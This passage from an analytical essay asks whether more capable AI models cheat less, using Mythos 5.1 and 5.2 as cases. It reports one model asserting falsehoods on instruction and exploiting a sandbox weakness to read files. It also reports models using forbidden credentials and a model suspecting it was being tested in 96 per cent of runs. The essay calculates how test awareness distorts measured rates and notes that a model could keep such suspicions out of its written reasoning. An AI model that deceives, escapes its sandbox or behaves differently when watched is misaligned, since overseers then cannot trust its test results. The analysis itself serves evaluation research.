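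Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which came between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. An outside tester also saw it exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files elsewhere, which Anthropic rated low in severity. A model can evidently improve in one kind of honesty and get worse in another, so a single cheating rate is a poor measure of how far to trust it.

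The fall to 3.1 per cent came despite an increase in ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports gains in coding and reasoning, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Mythos 5.2 the most powerful model in the world. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, says the model is better at finding security flaws. That skill is much of what a model needs to escape a sandbox. If Mythos 5.2 could have escaped more easily than its predecessor but did so far less often, it had probably become less willing to, at least in the test.

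Using forbidden credentials is not always gaming, because a model might take them to finish a user's task properly, which breaks a rule without producing a false result. The test is still relevant evidence that more capable models can show more restraint, because it involves the same choice between doing what scores well and doing what the developer allows.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can also do well in a test because it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and said that this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 per cent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such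 an evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

A short calculation shows why this matters. Let *r* be the proportion of test runs in which a model suspects a test. Let *x* be how often it breaks the rules when it suspects one, and *y* how often it does so otherwise. The test then reports a rate of

*rx* + (1 − *r*)*y*

Suppose *r* is 96 per cent and the reported rate is 3.1 per cent. This result could come from a model that rarely breaks the rules when it suspects nothing, or from one that usually does. If suspicion makes no difference, the model also breaks the rules 3.1 per cent of the time when it suspects nothing. If it never breaks them when it suspects a test, all of the violations come from the other 4 per cent of runs, and its rate in those runs is about 78 per cent.

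These are extremes, and the 96 per cent comes from a different test, so they do not show that Mythos 5.2 breaks the rules 78 per cent of the time in ordinary use. A model may also consider that something might be a test without being convinced of it. It might even behave worse when it suspects a test, if it decides that the credentials are fake and using them will hurt nobody. The reported rate would then exaggerate the danger.

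Recognising tests is a skill that is likely to improve with general ability. A subject who can tell when someone is checking can avoid the penalty and still game at other times. The students who resumed gaming when their teacher walked away could simply see that the teacher had gone. An AI model has to notice subtler signs, such as an implausible company name or a password left in a convenient place. A weaker model that misses these signs will behave in the test much as it does elsewhere, so the test may be more accurate for weak models than for strong ones. A comparison between the two could then suggest that cheating falls with ability, even if stronger models cheat just as much outside the test.

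Monitoring models in real use avoids part of this problem. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1, it found no overtly malicious actions, deliberate underperformance or long-running deception. This is reassuring evidence against conspicuous misconduct, but weaker evidence against subtle cheating, which the monitoring might miss.

Researchers can also learn from the test runs in which a model voices no suspicion. If a model voices suspicion in 96 per cent of 1,000 runs, about 40 runs remain. If it broke the rules in none of those, its true rate of rule-breaking in such runs would probably be below about 7 per cent, far less than the 39 per cent for Mythos 5. This would be good evidence of a real improvement, provided that the 40 scenarios gave the model as much reason to break the rules as the others did. The evidence would be weaker if the model had learned to keep its suspicions out of its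 written reasoning, because it would then have recognised the test in some of the 40 runs without mentioning it.
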